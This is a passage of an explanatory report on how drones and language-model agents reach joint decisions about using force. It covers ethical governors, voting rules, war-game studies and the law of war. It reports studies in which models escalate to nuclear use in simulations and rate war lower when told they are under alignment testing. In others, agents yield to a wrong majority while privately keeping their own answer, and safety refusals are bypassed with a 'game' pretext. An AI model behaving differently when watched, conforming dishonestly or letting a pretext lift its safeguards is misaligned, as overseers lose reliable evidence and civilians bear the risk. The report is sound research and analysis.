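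No rule can satisfy all these demands when a group of two or more must judge two separate propositions, as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim. The tanker case has this structure. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) describes this theorem as the first of many such results.

A designer therefore has to give up at least one demand. One option is to limit how the units can disagree. If the designer can line up an odd number of units so that, on every proposition, all the yes votes are at one end, majority voting gives the middle unit's answers, which are consistent. The three armies with limits of ten, five and two deaths fit this pattern if their drones agree that the target is military. In the tanker case, B and C are strict about different things, so no line-up works. Allies could avoid the dilemma by agreeing before the mission on what counts as a military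 target and differing only on the limit.

Another option is to give one unit or person the authority to decide. The designer could also give some propositions priority, for example by having the units vote on the findings and letting the result determine the action.

The group can also leave some questions unanswered. The units disagree about whether the tanker is a military target, so under a unanimity rule the group makes no finding and the default applies. For a parked tanker, holding fire by default is probably the solution with the fewest drawbacks.

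### A weapon that can block its own attack

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine within a safe range of speeds.

The governor first turns sensor data into statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". If the identification is certain enough, it checks these statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack. If there is none, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement require an attack on this kind of target, and blocks the attack if they don't. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for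 Unmanned Systems*, argue that a robot should use lethal force only when its orders oblige it to.

The governor then checks proportionality. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would cause the least harm. If the harm is still too great, it tries a weaker weapon. A table limits collateral damage to none at the lowest of five levels of military necessity, low at the second, medium at the third and fourth, and high at the fifth. The designers invented these values for their demonstration.

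In one simulation, the governor stopped a drone from attacking fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. In another, a convoy was close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

People can override the governor in either direction, but Arkin and colleagues made it much easier to stop an attack than to force one. One operator can stop an attack immediately. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared this control to a big red button marked "don't shoot". To fire after the governor has blocked an attack, two authorized people must each send a coded message. The operator must also acknowledge every rule the attack might violate, and the system reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest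 that it may be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system can only err by not firing.

### When one governor blocks and another permits

Arkin's design is for a single robot. If each drone in a group has its own governor, a governor that blocks an attack stops only its own drone, and the others can still attack. An auction would steer the attack towards drones with looser rules, because the blocked drones would not bid. Something similar happens when a coalition headquarters offers a target to another country after a red card holder has refused it.

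*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) calls it an open question which norms autonomous agents should follow when they disagree. For armed groups of these agents, there are at least four possible answers.

Designers could make any block final. In the truck example, the drone with the limit of two would stop the attack. Each army could keep its rules of engagement secret, because its drone would only have to send a yes or no. But as with any unanimity rule, wrongful blocks would accumulate, and one ally could stop the whole operation by programming its drone to block everything.

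The allies could instead merge their rules before the mission and apply the strictest version of each. The limit would again be two deaths, but the group would apply it to a shared picture of the scene, so one drone's faulty camera would not necessarily stop the attack. However, the allies would have to reveal their rules to one another, and the merged set could be stricter than any one ally's rules, for example if one ally contributed the low limit and another a ban on attacks at night.

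A group that merges its units' prohibitions always has a permissible option, because holding fire satisfies them all. Duties to act are harder to merge. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all of an agent's values. If one army's rules require its drones to protect a convoy and another's forbid the only attack that would save it, the merged rules conflict in this way. Applying the strictest rule doesn't resolve the conflict, because each army could claim that its own rule is the strictest.

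A third approach comes from philosophical work on moral uncertainty. The group assigns a probability to each moral view, multiplies it by the value that view gives to attacking, and adds up the results. It calculates the same total for holding fire, and attacks if the total for attacking is higher. Unlike a vote, this accounts for how strongly each view favours or opposes the attack.

To apply this to the truck, suppose each army's limit is the number of deaths at which it considers an attack neither better nor worse than holding fire. The three views are equally probable, and holding fire is worth zero points. The engineers still need a common scale. They could assume that destroying the truck is worth 20 points under every view, so each death subtracts 2, 4 or 10 points depending on the army. Or they could assume that each death subtracts 1 point under every view, so destroying the truck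 is worth 10, 5 or 2 points. The table shows the value of an attack that kills four civilians.

| Army's limit | Truck worth 20 under every view | One death costs 1 under every view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | +12 | +6 |
| 5 deaths | +4 | +1 |
| 2 deaths | −20 | −2 |
| Average | −1.3 | +1.7 |

The group holds fire on the first scale and attacks on the second, although the armies' limits are the same in both cases. Nothing about the truck or the armies' orders determines which scale is correct. An absolute prohibition doesn't fit on either scale. If the engineers give it an infinite penalty, any probability above zero blocks the attack, and the method becomes a veto. Expected moral value looks like a poor way to settle disputes between allies, because whoever sets the scale can determine the result.

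The group could also refer the matter to a person. This resolves the deadlock, but the person also follows a set of rules. An officer from the army with the limit of five would approve the strike, and one from the army with the limit of two would refuse it. The allies would have to agree in advance on whose rules the officer applies and what the drones do while they wait.

The officer also needs to know why one drone dissented, not just that the count was 2–1. *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) considers how a machine could combine the moral rules of its manufacturer, its users and society. It argues that a yes or no from each is not enough and proposes combining their norms through argument. Arkin's governor already records which rule caused a block. With that information, the officer could tell whether the dissenting drone has detected more civilians, which would be a reason to look again, or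 has a lower limit, which would be a question for the allies' agreement.

For planned strikes, merging the rules beforehand seems the best of the four options. The allies can argue about the limit without time pressure and test the result. An officer would still have to resolve conflicts between a duty and a prohibition, and a final block remains useful for allies who won't disclose their rules.

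### Should a weapon be able to refuse?

Arkin and colleagues say an armed robot should refuse an unethical order, just as soldiers are bound to obey only lawful ones. They also think a robot could show more restraint than a soldier. Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can program it to risk being destroyed rather than kill a bystander. For instance, it could fly closer to identify a person holding a metal pipe, while a frightened soldier might shoot.

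A governor would also add a check that nuclear missile crews lack, because it evaluates the attack itself. It could reject an order to bomb a hospital even if the order was genuine. In a group, this protection is greater if separate teams write the governors, because the governors are then less likely to share the same errors.

One objection is that no set of coded rules can capture proportionality. Arkin's table reduces it to five levels of necessity and four of damage, but someone still has to decide whether a truck beside a clinic is level two or three. If two drones rate it differently and the expected damage is medium, one drone's governor blocks the attack and the other's permits it. The table does make this judgment explicit and open to inspection.

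Language models do not clearly solve the problem either. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best models averaged 95.4% and the weakest 81.1%. The models were better at identifying facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values or applying proportionality. Even the high scores have limited meaning. One question describes an attack expected to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive. A model that knows the rule can answer correctly without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive. Many of the models were also small, or were several generations old by late 2026.

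Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, prove a more abstract limit. In their example, a robot is holding an engineer who wrote the control software for a railway switch. It should release her only if the software can never send a train towards workers on the track. Even with the complete code and unlimited time, no program for the robot can make the right choice for every possible piece of control software. The proof builds on Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

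This doesn't prevent a governor from handling ordinary attacks correctly. It matters more when allies want to check one another's governors, because no automatic checker can determine for every possible governor whether it would ever permit a forbidden attack. Allies can avoid this problem by accepting only governors simple enough to test completely, such as fixed lists and tables.

Military officials object, more practically, that a weapon that may refuse is unreliable. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars" (Albergotti, 2026, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*). Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon asked for "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed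 contract does not include it. The Pentagon holds that the military should decide how to use a model within the law, as it does with any other equipment.

Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, reports that Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against autonomous targeting because it considered frontier AI too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A source close to the company warned of friendly fire and unintended escalation. Anthropic fears that a model will attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon fears that it will refuse a lawful order.

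Some evidence supports both. No model that Johns and colleagues tested refused more than 1.7% of the questions, but the refusals tended to concern high-stakes matters such as when troops may attack. Words like "engage" seemed to trigger some of them. Refusals can also be too easy to get around. Terrill reports that in the Vals AI tests, almost all the models identified targets once the researchers told them it was for a game. A safeguard like that could block a lawful attack because of how the request was worded, and permit an unlawful one because someone lied about its purpose.

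*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a machine should give reasons for every refusal and that users should be able to override some refusals. A user who accepts liability can override a refusal based on illegality, but not one based on danger to others nearby, because those people have not consented to the risk. This works for a taxi or a factory robot, but the scheme gives conflicting answers about whether an operator may override a weapon's refusal to carry out an unlawful strike beside a clinic, because the strike would also endanger bystanders.

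They also distinguish refusals that follow a fixed procedure from those that a machine learns from experience. For weapons, the fixed kind has a clear advantage because commanders can predict it. If a drone never attacks within 200 metres of a hospital, its commander knows this beforehand and can plan another way to deal with a rocket launcher there. If its refusals are learned and depend on the wording of the order, the commander may discover the problem only when the launcher is about to fire. Arkin and colleagues likewise rule out any learned change to the governor's rules during a mission.

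## Do language models grow more willing to use force when they deliberate together?

Language models can discuss a target in plain words before they vote. During the discussion, a model may share a fact that the others missed, or the others may persuade it to drop its objection. In experiments with moral dilemmas, discussion made models more willing to accept some kinds of harm. Its effect on decisions to attack is still largely unknown, because nearly all war games with language models put a single model in charge of each side.

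### Moral dilemmas, alone and in groups

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave a standard set of dilemmas from psychology to six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ). Each model first worked alone, rating the harmful action in each dilemma from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable). In a separate group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds and were told to work towards a shared judgment. Each copy gave a rating in every round and reflected privately at the end. The researchers ran every trial three times.

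On personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, groups rated the harm as more acceptable than single models did. Discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8 (a logit coefficient of 0.594). For example, if a single model rated an action 5 or higher half the time, a group member would do so about 64% of the time. Ratings did not change significantly on impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves many.

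All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. Gemma 3's coefficient was 1.65, which multiplies the odds by about five, and Qwen3's was 1.23. GPT-4.1 had the lowest coefficient, 0.57, and its shift was significant only in groups of three. Across all the models, pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

Launching a missile from a distant drone is more like flipping the switch than like pushing someone, so the main result doesn't show that a group of models would be more willing to fire. But it isn't very reassuring either, because on a separate set of dilemmas drawn from real events, groups gave higher ratings both to killing one person to save many and to lesser harms, with an overall coefficient of 2.12.

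The groups in the experiment also had little disagreement to settle, since each consisted of copies of one model. Group members wrote six rounds of argument before their final answer, so some of the shift may come from longer reasoning rather than from interaction with other agents.

Human groups show a similar shift, but apparently for a different reason. Psychologists use a questionnaire that separates how much weight a person gives to consequences in moral judgments, how much they give to moral rules, and how much they prefer to do nothing. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that human groups gave more weight to consequences and no less to rules.

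The models' average result roughly fit this pattern, but the individual models' results did not. Groups of GPT-4.1 and groups of Llama 3.3 both became more willing to break a rule when breaking it gave the best outcome, but the Llama groups also became more favourable to some actions with bad overall outcomes. On another scale, five of the six models became more accepting of harming one person as a means of helping others. The paper reports that groups also became more impartial between strangers and people they knew, but its figures for the individual models, all negative or close to zero, are hard to reconcile with this.

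The reason for the shift matters for weapons because much of the law of war consists of rules. Closer attention to consequences might lead a group to count the people near a truck more carefully, but a group that gave rules less weight might agree to bomb a working hospital because doing so seemed to save more lives overall.

Discussion doesn't always push models towards extremes. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups of agents ended up close to where they started, with an average shift of −0.09 scale points across 24 configurations. The dilemma result therefore seems to depend on the subject or on how the researchers set up the discussion.

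### War games with one model on each side

Research on language models in war games grew rapidly in 2024. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put eight agents in charge of eight imaginary nations, with the same model running all eight agents in each simulation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes their finding that all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons.

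In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level.

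Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 more than the other models. It reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. If a committee of such models were losing, perhaps none of its members would propose backing down.

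Tests of single decisions have found less escalation. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

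The benchmark has no group discussions, but it runs each model five times on each prompt, and these runs resemble a committee of five copies that vote without talking. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the prompts, some runs of a model chose a nuclear option and others did not. Copies of one model often make the same errors on factual questions, but they can disagree about whether to escalate even with the same knowledge.

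Even the language a model reasons in can change whether it recommends a nuclear launch. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which each of three models recommended a launch.

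| Model and situation | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, sides evenly matched | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, already winning | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing badly | 90% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, already winning | 53% | 13% |

GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. Claude Sonnet launched 93% of the time when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Without that instruction, it had launched 40% of the time in the same situation in English, so an apparently neutral request for analysis more than doubled the rate.

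Results from such tests may also depend on whether the model is told that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models, which rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models' ratings without that sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 models' ratings when it was included. A committee of models may therefore show less restraint in use than in an announced safety test.

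### Has anyone tested a committee?

In these studies, models confront each other as enemies or give advice alone. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which several current models on the same side vote on whether to attack.

The closest study to this question is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared 48 teams of national security experts with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a crisis between the United States and China. A single model generated the whole conversation of a six-person team and then the team's decision. When the conversation was longer, the choices became more aggressive, and options such as "Hold Fire At All Costs" became less common. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this brought the choices closer to those of the human teams, so the added aggression was not simply a machine error.

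The simulated members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to reach agreement through discussion didn't fix this. Since one model wrote every part, the study shows how a longer script affects a single model's choice, but it is much weaker evidence of how separate agents would influence each other.

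*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) did use separate agents, though for a business decision. OpenAI's o4-mini divided research money between two divisions of a company after an earlier investment in one of them had gone badly. A single copy gave the failing division less than a quarter of the money on average. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they stuck with the failing division in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other only advised.

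A group of armed agents could make a similar mistake by continuing an attack after new images cast doubt on the target. But the experiment tested only one model on one kind of problem, and results about investments may not apply to attacks. Still, it suggests that giving two agents equal votes may offer less protection than it seems to, even when each agent would have judged sensibly alone.

### What happens to the lone dissenter

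*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested whether an agent keeps a correct answer when three others unanimously give a wrong one. For example, the agent completes a sentence about the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. It answers Madrid, three scripted agents answer Rome, and it answers again. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the group's wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. A single opponent rarely changed an agent's answer. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently.

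Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity as they gave their second answer. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the country behind their original answer, Spain in this example, more strongly than an unrelated country. They had changed their answer but kept the reasoning that contradicted it. If an operator sees four votes to attack, one may therefore come from an agent whose reasoning still supports an objection.

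Conformity can undo the protection of a unanimity rule. Suppose four agents must all agree before an attack, and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If they discuss the target first, a lone agent that favours holding fire may give in. The table shows the results at the rates Ni and Zou measured, ignoring any other effect of the discussion.

| Chance that a lone dissenter gives in | Non-targets attacked | Real targets attacked |
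|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 65.6% |
| 8% | 0.04% | 67.9% |
| 39% | 0.15% | 77.0% |
| 90% | 0.33% | 91.9% |
| 100% | 0.37% | 94.8% |

The last row is equivalent to a rule that requires three of four votes. Conformity makes wrongful attacks up to 37 times as likely, but it also reduces missed threats, and requiring three of four votes might be the better rule in some places. But designers who chose unanimity would get a different rule without knowing it, and which rule they got would depend on the model.

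Other studies find strong conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy, but the rate of public conformity was 55% to 65% in groups of both 10 and 40. The prompt had told the dissenters to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so their conformity partly reflected their instructions. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that a simple model of majority pressure described language models better than it described people. Agents helped their group when they followed a majority with a better answer, but a single switch to a worse answer could cancel the gain from discussion.

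A dissenter can also win. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority grows. Let c be how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. Let a be how often an agent that does so also adopts that answer privately. Let γ be the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents from a wrong answer to the right one. A small correct minority grows only if c is below

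c* = γ ÷ (γ + a)

With the paper's illustrative values of a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold c* is 0.55. The correct minority grows by 27% in a round if agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, and shrinks by 28% if they hide it 80% of the time.

The researchers tested this on nine models with tasks in which each agent holds some private clues and only the combined clues reveal the answer. The three drones at the crossroads are in a similar position if only one can see the red cross. Groups answered more accurately after discussion than in a vote taken beforehand, but the improvement shrank as c rose above the critical value. When the researchers forced agents to always follow the majority, the improvement nearly disappeared.

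Models that reason at length before answering hid their dissent less often but were more likely to adopt the majority's view privately. They also tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold the others. Discussion helped more when the reasoning was switched off. Using a more capable reasoning model may therefore not preserve dissent.

This mathematics holds only if there is a right answer and agents who reconsider tend to move towards it, so it doesn't apply when allies disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

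### Votes first, mixed models and assigned dissenters

Of the possible safeguards, collecting votes before discussion has the best support, though only from tests without weapons. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. The models either gave their first verdicts simultaneously and then saw each other's reasons, or spoke in turn.

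When the models gave their first verdicts simultaneously, GPT-4.1 later changed its verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini. When the models gave their verdicts in turn, it conformed strongly to the earlier ones. The same model can therefore keep its own verdict or follow the others depending on when it has to commit to one. If the first drone to report a target also votes first, its mistake could spread to the other drones before they vote.

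An agent also needs to see its own earlier vote. When Ni and Zou hid an agent's first answer from it, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. A designer could also let discussion change a vote from attack to hold, but allow a change from hold to attack only after a unit has taken a new look at the target. This rule, which nobody appears to have tried, would stop a group from talking itself into an attack, but the group would miss more threats.

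The effect of mixing models is harder to judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen paired different models, and between 53% and 66% of disputes ended in immediate agreement, depending on the pair. In the rest, some models yielded more often than others. Claude changed its verdict in 28% of its disputes with GPT-4.1, and Gemini did so in 41%, so GPT-4.1 had more influence than its single vote implied. In a force that mixed models, the model that changed its verdict least often could end up determining the decision.

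Models from different companies tend to make different decisions about force. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their choices on escalation. A committee's decision therefore depends heavily on which models are in it, since one with more models like GLM-4.7 would presumably threaten nuclear force more often than one with more models like ERNIE. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models resist a wrong consensus more when it comes from agents outside their own group, but they do so by discounting the outsiders, without checking the facts. They might discount a correct warning from outsiders in the same way.

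Touchent's results suggest that a mixed group could be made from copies of one model reasoning about the same target in different languages. This would add variety only if the model's answers depend on the language, and it remains untested in a group.

The case for assigning a dissenter comes mainly from research on people. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, described in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, people went along with a wrong majority about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person gave the right answer. Keshmirian and colleagues proposed dissenting voices as a remedy for the shift they found but did not test them. Lamparth and colleagues came closest to testing this in a military setting when they described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description changed the decisions significantly.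 However, one older model wrote every member's part, so a separate agent with its own instructions might have more effect.

Mansuri and colleagues tried a milder approach and told every agent to answer honestly and not hide disagreement. Agents withheld less and their discussion became more useful, while telling them to value cohesion had the opposite effect. The honesty instruction also avoids a weakness of the assigned dissenter, which the others may learn to ignore because it objects to everything. But telling agents to speak up doesn't make the others listen. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents always to state their own view, the result improved for only one of four models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already said in public what they answered in private.

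## What does the law require when the units are in doubt, and who answers for the result?

When a drone or a language model votes to hold fire, its vote is also information about the target, and the law of war governs what people must do with such information. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing humanitarian law applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. The most detailed rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States has signed but not ratified it.

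### What attackers must do when they are unsure

Under Article 50(1), attackers who are in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers are in doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, they must presume that it is not.

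The drones disagree about what the vehicle at the crossroads is. Article 57 covers this more directly than the second rule, which concerns how the enemy uses a normally civilian object. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. Ambulances have that protection even if they belong to an army. Armed forces generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A second pass that uses a minute of battery life is feasible, while an hour of circling within range of enemy air defences may not be.

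Article 57 also applies after launch. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Becomes apparent" requires more than doubt. If one of three drones relabels the target as an "ambulance" while a bomb is falling, that alone might not oblige anyone to steer the bomb away, though the same label a minute earlier would have been a reason to check the target again.

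Some disagreements do not raise this kind of doubt. If one drone counts two people near the truck and another counts nine, the Protocol has no rule that the higher count prevails. The commander has to judge how much harm to expect and whether it is excessive. A drone may vote to hold because its own army has stricter orders, even if the target's status is not in doubt. A dispute over which drone should attack usually has no bearing on whether the target is lawful.

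The Protocol also sets no percentage for doubt. Taken literally, the rule would prohibit attacking after a unanimous vote that leaves a 3% chance of error. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after assessing the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably have believed that the target was military. By that test, a 2–1 vote on a road with few military vehicles is weak support for an attack, because it leaves only about a one-in-three chance that the target is military.

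### The American presumption

According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the duty to verify targets binds the United States too, because it is also a rule of customary international law. The presumption of civilian status is more contested. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law contains such a presumption. In July 2023, it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

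This brought American policy closer to the Protocol, but the two tests still differ. The Protocol's presumption applies when there is doubt, while the 2023 wording applies it from the start and lets information remove it. The manual does not specify how strong that information must be. A commander following the manual could argue that two labels of "military truck" indicate a military objective, but an officer applying the Protocol would also have to explain why the third label left no doubt. Allies with identical drones could therefore treat the same split vote differently.

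### Does one dissenting unit create legal doubt?

The strictest answer is that disagreement among the drones always counts as doubt. A commander who relies on them can't honestly claim to be sure when some identify a vehicle as a truck and others as an ambulance. This rule is easy to program and easy for an investigator to check. It also errs on the side of civilians, which is the purpose of presuming civilian status in cases of doubt.

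Treating any dissent as legal doubt would in practice require unanimity, so the group would miss more threats. An enemy who captured or blinded one drone could make it unlawful for the group to attack any tank in the area. If only dissent counted as doubt, a force could also avoid doubt by sending a lone drone, even though, under the error rates used earlier, its vote to attack is exactly as weak as a 2–1 vote from three drones.

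Another answer is that the amount of doubt a dissenting unit creates depends on how reliable it is. Soldiers already give more weight to a report from a sentry who had a clear view than to one from a sentry who was looking into the sun. Similarly, a drone that rarely makes mistakes and can see the side of the vehicle could create serious doubt even if ten others disagreed, while a drone with a cracked lens that always votes to hold fire would create very little.

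The drawback is that someone has to estimate each unit's reliability, often months before the attack and in better weather. If engineers give one camera too little weight, its warnings will never count as doubt, however often they are right. The weights therefore affect what counts as doubt under the law, but a lawyer may never have reviewed them.

On a third view, only a human commander can be in doubt in the legal sense. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, noted that humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The label "ambulance" would then be evidence, like a blip on a radar screen, and the legal question would be how a person interpreted it.

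This is right about whom the law binds, but as a rule for when to hold fire it has a loophole, because a commander could avoid doubt by using software that displays only the majority's answer. The duty to verify largely closes the loophole, since it extends to information the commander could feasibly have obtained, and a vote that the group's own computers have already received is easy to obtain. The most defensible position is therefore that people carry the duty and must take a dissent as seriously as the dissenting unit's record and view of the target deserve.

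### When holding fire also costs lives

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence", so its rules on attacks also bind defenders. Suppose a vehicle speeds towards a checkpoint, and two sensors classify it as a car bomb while a third classifies it as a family car. If the soldiers are in doubt, they must still presume that the occupants are civilians. Under Britain's 1998 declaration, this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

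In September 2026, diplomats at the UN talks considered wording that would require people to keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore's delegate objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats may arrive within seconds, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The delegate added that the law judges attackers by what they could anticipate and doesn't require perfect prediction.

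The danger to the defenders affects which precautions are feasible, but it doesn't make a dissenting sensor wrong. A ship that can safely track an object for another 30 seconds should use that time, while a ship that would be hit in ten seconds may have to act on a split vote.

The argument from self-defence is also weaker when only a machine is at risk, as Arkin and colleagues pointed out. Designers could let the group fire on a split vote to protect people but not itself. Not every state would accept that limit. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the UN text allows autonomous functions "for self-protection" within limits a person has authorized beforehand.

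### Who selects the target, and when?

Most definitions of autonomous weapons refer to selecting a target, but lawyers don't agree on what selecting means. Sari, a law professor at Exeter, argues that it is a process in which people and machines gradually narrow down the possible targets. A headquarters might decide to attack an enemy's supply lines, and a commander might then send drones to find military trucks in a particular zone. The drones would do only the last step, matching one vehicle to the description. On this account, even a fully autonomous weapon doesn't select its targets entirely by itself.

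Sari divides the duty of verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits attacking that kind of target, and identifying the individual person or object. In the crossroads example, a lawyer can decide before launch that military trucks are lawful targets, but nobody can determine at that point whether a particular vehicle is one. Sari concludes that people cannot complete the duty when they activate the weapon, because the duty applies to the actual target and lasts until someone or something has identified it.

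The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, appears to take the stricter view that the operator must finish verifying before launch. If that view is right, a commander could hardly launch drones that might disagree about their targets, except into an area where everything matching the target description is certain to be a lawful target. If Sari is right, the vote at the crossroads is part of the verification, so a force that chose a careless decision rule would have verified carelessly even if every drone worked as designed.

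The timing also affects decisions about civilian harm. As Sari notes, attackers can weigh the expected harm against the military advantage only once they know that the target is military. A commander who leaves verification to the drones therefore also leaves this proportionality judgment unfinished. Even if the drones agree that the truck beside the clinic is military, a person must still decide whether to strike it there, either at the time or by setting a limit in advance.

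In 2018, the lawyers Francis Grimal and Jae Sundaram examined whether combat drones that operate as "hives" or swarms could comply with the law of war. The Protocol doesn't prohibit units from choosing a target by consensus, but consensus doesn't satisfy the duty to verify the target. Even if seven drones with the same software all vote to attack, the commander may still have neglected a feasible precaution, such as checking an image from a different kind of sensor.

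The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to make such disputes rarer by asking states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service before the strike. Three drones could agree that it was the right bus and still attack it wrongfully because their information about its passengers was out of date. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people.

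### Weapons that lose contact or exceed their limits

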